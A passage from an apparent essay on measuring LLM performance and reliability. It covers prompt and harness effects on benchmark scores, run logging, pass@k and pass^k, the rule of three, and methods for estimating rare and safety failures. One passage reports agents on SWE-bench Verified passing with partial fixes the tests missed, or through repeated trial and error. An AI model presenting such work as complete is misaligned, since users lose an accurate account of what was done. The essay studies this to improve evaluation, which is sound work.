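Even if everything above is held constant, the comparison may still favour one model. People who have used a prompt for a year have usually adjusted it to suit the old model, perhaps adding a sentence because the model kept omitting the file header, or removing one that caused confusion. A new model that behaves differently won't get the same help from that wording. As with the prime-number test of GPT-4, repeating the run wouldn't reveal the problem.

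Anthropic says that each model behaves slightly differently and that before every release it spends time adapting its own product, Claude Code, to the new model.

Results on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, show how much the harness can affect a score. Princeton University's leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists that model at 42 per cent with CORE-Agent, the harness the researchers had been using. The page *Claude Code* lists it at 78 per cent with Anthropic's harness of that name. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42 per cent with Claude Code and almost 10 points more with CORE-Agent. The newer model was therefore almost 10 points behind the older one with CORE-Agent but 36 points ahead with Claude Code. According to the researchers' note on *CORE-Bench Hard*, Nicholas Carlini produced the Claude Code version, and correcting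 a few grading errors by hand raised the score further, after which the researchers declared the benchmark solved.

The usual defense of an untuned prompt is that it measures what an ordinary user gets. Carlini defended his own benchmark this way, and I think he's right up to a point, since most people don't rewrite their requests for each new model. If you're deciding whether to switch tomorrow, the score with your usual wording is the relevant one. But it's a poor guide to what the model can do with a better prompt, and it may understate what you'll get yourself after a few weeks of learning how it responds.

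The reply is also weaker if someone has polished the prompt on one particular model, because the prompt is then no longer untuned. A tester can avoid this by writing prompts without trying them on any model first, or by writing two or three wordings of each prompt in advance, giving every model all of them, and averaging the results. Tuning the prompt separately for each model is risky, though it seems fairer. Epoch AI points out that customising the harness for each model can turn into tuning for the test itself, and makes models harder to compare. Anyone who tunes prompts for each model should give every model the same number of revisions, on practice prompts that don't count.

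### What to record with each run

Few of these faults show up in a score. Most leave traces elsewhere, which a script can save automatically.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Full model name, with any version date, and the time of the run | An update under an unchanged name, or a fault that the provider reports later |
| Host, type of account, and any service in between | A fault that affects only one route |
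| Harness version, system prompt and tools | A change in the program around the model |
| Reasoning level requested, and reasoning tokens used | A setting that never reached the model |
| Temperature, limits on output and time, and the machine | Different treatment of two models |
| How each attempt ended: finished, refused, cut off, timed out or blocked | Failures that came from the service or the limits |
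| Total tokens, tool calls and running time | A change that hasn't yet moved the pass rate |

MarginLab logs most of the measures in the last row. They can be more sensitive than the pass rate, because every attempt gives a number instead of a pass or a fail. If a model uses half its usual tokens on nearly all of 50 tasks, one day of results is enough to suggest that a setting has changed.

It also helps to run an older model alongside the new one as a control. If the old model suddenly fails prompts it has always passed, the harness or the grading is the first place to look. An open-weight model on the tester's own computer makes the best control, since no provider can change it. A null test, by contrast, measures only the random part of the variation, because its two runs are made back to back under the same conditions.

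If the records show a fault, the tester should drop the first run, whatever it scored, and rerun the whole set, not just the failed prompts. The tester should decide before the first run what counts as a fault. A bad answer alone wouldn't count, but an answer cut off by a limit that the tester set too low would, and the tester must then apply the new limit to every model.

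## What a single attempt cannot show about rare failures, best performance and consistency

Suppose one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each prompt in a set, and another always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest. Both have an expected score of 50 per cent on a single run. But if a tester gives each model five attempts at every prompt, the first model would pass all five on about 3 per cent of prompts (0.5⁵) and at least one on about 97 per cent. For the second model, both figures are 50 per cent.

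One run estimates the average chance of success on a first attempt, which is the same for both models. A second run would tell them apart, because on a set of 20 prompts the first model's result would change on about ten and the second model's on none.

### Counting at least one success, or nothing but successes

There are two standard measures for repeated attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k (read "pass hat k"). With $p_i$ for the success probability on prompt i, and n prompts,

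$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^k.$$

Programmers use pass@k because automatic tests can pick out the working program from several tries. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, proposed pass^k for work where an agent must succeed every time.

To estimate either one, the tester needs at least k runs. If the tester makes m attempts at a prompt and c of them succeed, the estimates for that prompt are

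$$1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \quad\text{for pass@}k, \qquad \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \quad\text{for pass}^{\wedge}k.$$

These formulas count every way of choosing k of the m attempts. Suppose a model passes three attempts out of five, and k is 2. Of the ten possible pairs, three contain two passes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. Putting the measured rate of 0.6 into the earlier formulas instead gives 0.36 and 0.84. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. For a similar reason, it overestimates pass^k.

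Applying the score for the whole set to each prompt causes a much larger error. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on 500 tasks. The table compares their results with those expected from the same average if every task were equally hard.

| Agent | First attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| The same average, equally hard tasks | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
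| Devstral 2, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| The same average, equally hard tasks | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

The true pass@5 and pass^5 always lie between the first-attempt average and the values they would have if all tasks were equally hard. With an average of 60 per cent, pass@5 could therefore be anywhere from 60 to 99 per cent, and pass^5 anywhere from 8 to 60 per cent. A single run can't narrow those ranges, and its estimate of the average also has some error.

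*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the first-attempt average to measure consistency separately from average success. The same ratio for five attempts is the probability that an agent that has just passed a task will pass it four more times in a row. This is 45 per cent for DeepSWE-preview and 77 per cent for Devstral 2. After a first failure, the probability that at least one of the next four attempts succeeds is 28 per cent for DeepSWE-preview and 35 per cent for Devstral 2.

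### A success shows more than a failure

A model that writes a correct program once can write that program, but one that fails once may have been unlucky or had an unclear prompt. The writer Gwern Branwen made this point in *GPT 3* in 2020, under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". He compared testing a model to giving a child an IQ test. Children hardly ever get a top score by accident, but they can easily get a low one because they are frightened, bored or not fluent in the language.

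Gwern's point was about prompts as much as chance. GPT-3 had done worse than random guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and better prompts raised its score above 70 per cent. He also describes how Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would fail, using a text-adventure game built on a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

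Gwern blames the game for the difference, and he is probably right that it was a poor substitute for the model. But Marcus and Davis had picked those questions because the first answers failed, so some second answers would probably have passed even in the game, through regression to the mean.

If taken too far, the principle would make it impossible to show that a model can't do something, since there is always another prompt to try. Repeated failures are still evidence against the narrower claim that the model can usually solve this prompt with this wording and these settings, which is often the claim that matters. A model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts can do it, but that is little help to someone who needs an answer today and can't recognise the right one.

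### Passes that prove less than they seem to

A success is also weak evidence of ability when the answer is easy to guess. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If a tester thinks it equally likely that a model knows the answer or is guessing, one pass raises the probability that it knows from 50 to 80 per cent. If the tester allows ten attempts and counts any success, a model that makes a new random guess each time will pass 94 per cent of the time. One success among many attempts is convincing only for tasks nearly impossible to get right by chance, such as writing a long program or a proof.

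A program that passes its tests may still be the result of poor work. In *AgentLens* (unrelated to the paper of the same name by Podivilov and colleagues), Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) compared 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with other successful runs on the same task. Their score rewards taking similar steps to those other runs and working in a sensible order, such as reading the code, then editing it, then testing it. They classed the 122 lowest-scoring runs (10.7 per cent) as "Lucky Passes".

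| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked | 42 |
| A partial fix that passed because the tests missed the gap | 41 |
| A very short run with no checking | 19 |
| A valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| A very long, unfocused search | 5 |

Only the partial fixes, 3.6 per cent of the successful runs, clearly undermine the claim that the model did the task. Exposing them requires better tests rather than more attempts, because the same tests would accept the same partial fix again. The 15 unusual solutions aren't bad work, and scored low mainly because they differed from the other runs.

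The name "Lucky Pass" is a little misleading because it describes how the agent worked rather than its chance of succeeding again. An agent that tries things until the tests pass may pass reliably. Sahoo and colleagues point out that trial and error becomes a problem when tests are expensive or actions can't be undone. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5 per cent of successes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for GPT-4.1, so a tester who plans to let an agent work unsupervised has good reason to read the records of its successes.

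### What twenty clean attempts rule out

For rare failures the asymmetry is reversed. One failure proves that a model can fail, but a clean record doesn't prove that it can't. Suppose a model fails with probability q on each attempt. It gets through n independent attempts without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

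$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation 3/n, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q when q is small. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, nobody knows where the rule came from, but it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

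For 20 clean attempts, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9 per cent. The earlier interval for 20 passes out of 20 allowed a failure rate of 16 per cent because it was two-sided. A model that fails one time in eight has a 7 per cent chance of a perfect score on 20 prompts. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean attempts, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

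A tester may care more about the chance of a failure in future attempts than about the highest plausible failure rate. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely before the test, after 20 clean attempts there is a 49 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next 20. That assumption is too pessimistic for a model with a good record elsewhere, but the result shows that 20 clean attempts give little reassurance by themselves.

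As with scores, 20 attempts at a single prompt with no failures put an upper bound on the failure rate for that prompt only. Even 20 different prompts can easily miss the few inputs on which a model fails every time.

A single attempt can also miss safety failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sent models identical prompts many times and found safety failures in about 5.5 per cent of answers, even at temperature zero. At that rate, a tester who made 20 independent attempts would see no failures about a third of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 answers for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. Every model failed sometimes, and the estimated failure rates stabilized only after a moderate number of samples.

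### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

Ordinary sampling is impractical for measuring very rare failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes 10 million attempts. To look for a method that needs fewer attempts, they studied three small models on school maths problems, using templates with about 100,000 variants each.

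The failures clustered on particular values. In one template, 86 per cent of failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B came when the recipe used a ratio with one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. In another, 82 per cent of failures by gpt-oss-20b came when the problem contained the fraction 2/7.

Kim and colleagues' method learns which template values cause failures and tests them more often. It then corrects for the extra testing, so a failure on a variant tested ten times as often as usual counts for a tenth as much. For one model and template, the method needed 156 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling, although most of the savings were less than twentyfold. On one template, Qwen failed 0.0614 per cent of the time and gpt-oss 0.0254 per cent. Both models would probably look perfect on a private benchmark, even though Qwen failed more than twice as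 often.

These rates are for the majority vote of 16 answers, not for single answers. Voting removes most random slips and leaves the systematic mistakes, so the clustering would be weaker for someone who takes the first answer. The study also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. Still, it suggests an easy way to improve a private test. Changing any numbers or names in a prompt between attempts can expose failures that repeating the same text never would.

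### Forecasting failures from repeated answers

Two prompts can both pass a single attempt even though the model fails one of them once in 50 times and the other once in 50,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this hidden difference to forecast harmful behaviour in tests much larger than the ones they had run. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
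2. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line to how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

The line is straight only when −log(−log p) is plotted against log n, where p is the probability of the behaviour at the worst of n queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour 0.1 per cent of the time, and the worst of 1,000 produces it 1 per cent of the time. Extending the line gives about 5 per cent for the worst of 10,000 and 13 per cent for the worst of 100,000.

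Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For most tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, because sampling thousands of answers is expensive. In a smaller test that did sample answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 queries 100 or 500 times each. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst query would produce harmful answers more than half the time.

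A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than learning nothing from a test with no failures. The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which won't hold if attackers change their approach. It also needs at least a hundred or so queries, so someone with 20 prompts can't use it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, propose another way to reduce the number of attempts, by devoting more of the sampling to half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. This requires access to the model's internal state, so it won't work with most hosted models.

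Deliberately searching for a failure is easier than estimating its rate, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure doesn't show how probable it is. A prompt somebody spent a week designing to break a model may never come up in normal use.

For a task with several stages, what a clean record shows can depend heavily on what happens after a mistake. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. Suppose the task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1 per cent for at least 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after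 a mistake, the record supports the same conclusion for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than in the test.

### Which measure suits which user

Someone who will ask once and use the answer needs to know how likely a model is, on average, to succeed on the first attempt. One run of a representative set of tasks estimates that probability. This user has no reason to prefer either of the two models from the start of the section.

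Someone who can retry and check the result needs pass@k, and should prefer the model that solves every task half the time. Over five attempts, it has a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer, against 50 per cent for the other model. But as *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out, repetition only makes it likely that a correct answer is somewhere among the outputs, and the user still has to identify it. Suppose the user retries until an answer passes a check that accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the accepted answer is right 97 per cent of the time, but this falls to about half the time if each attempt has only a 5 per cent chance. Retrying therefore suits code with thorough tests better than a factual question that the user can't look up.

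If one failure would have serious consequences, the better choice is the model that always solves half the prompts, provided the user can find out which half and use the model only for those. The user should pick the few tasks they intend to hand over, vary the inputs, and run each task hundreds of times with an automatic check. A single run of 20 prompts helps this user mainly by ruling models out. One serious failure is enough reason not to leave a model unsupervised, but a run with no failures only makes the longer test worth doing.
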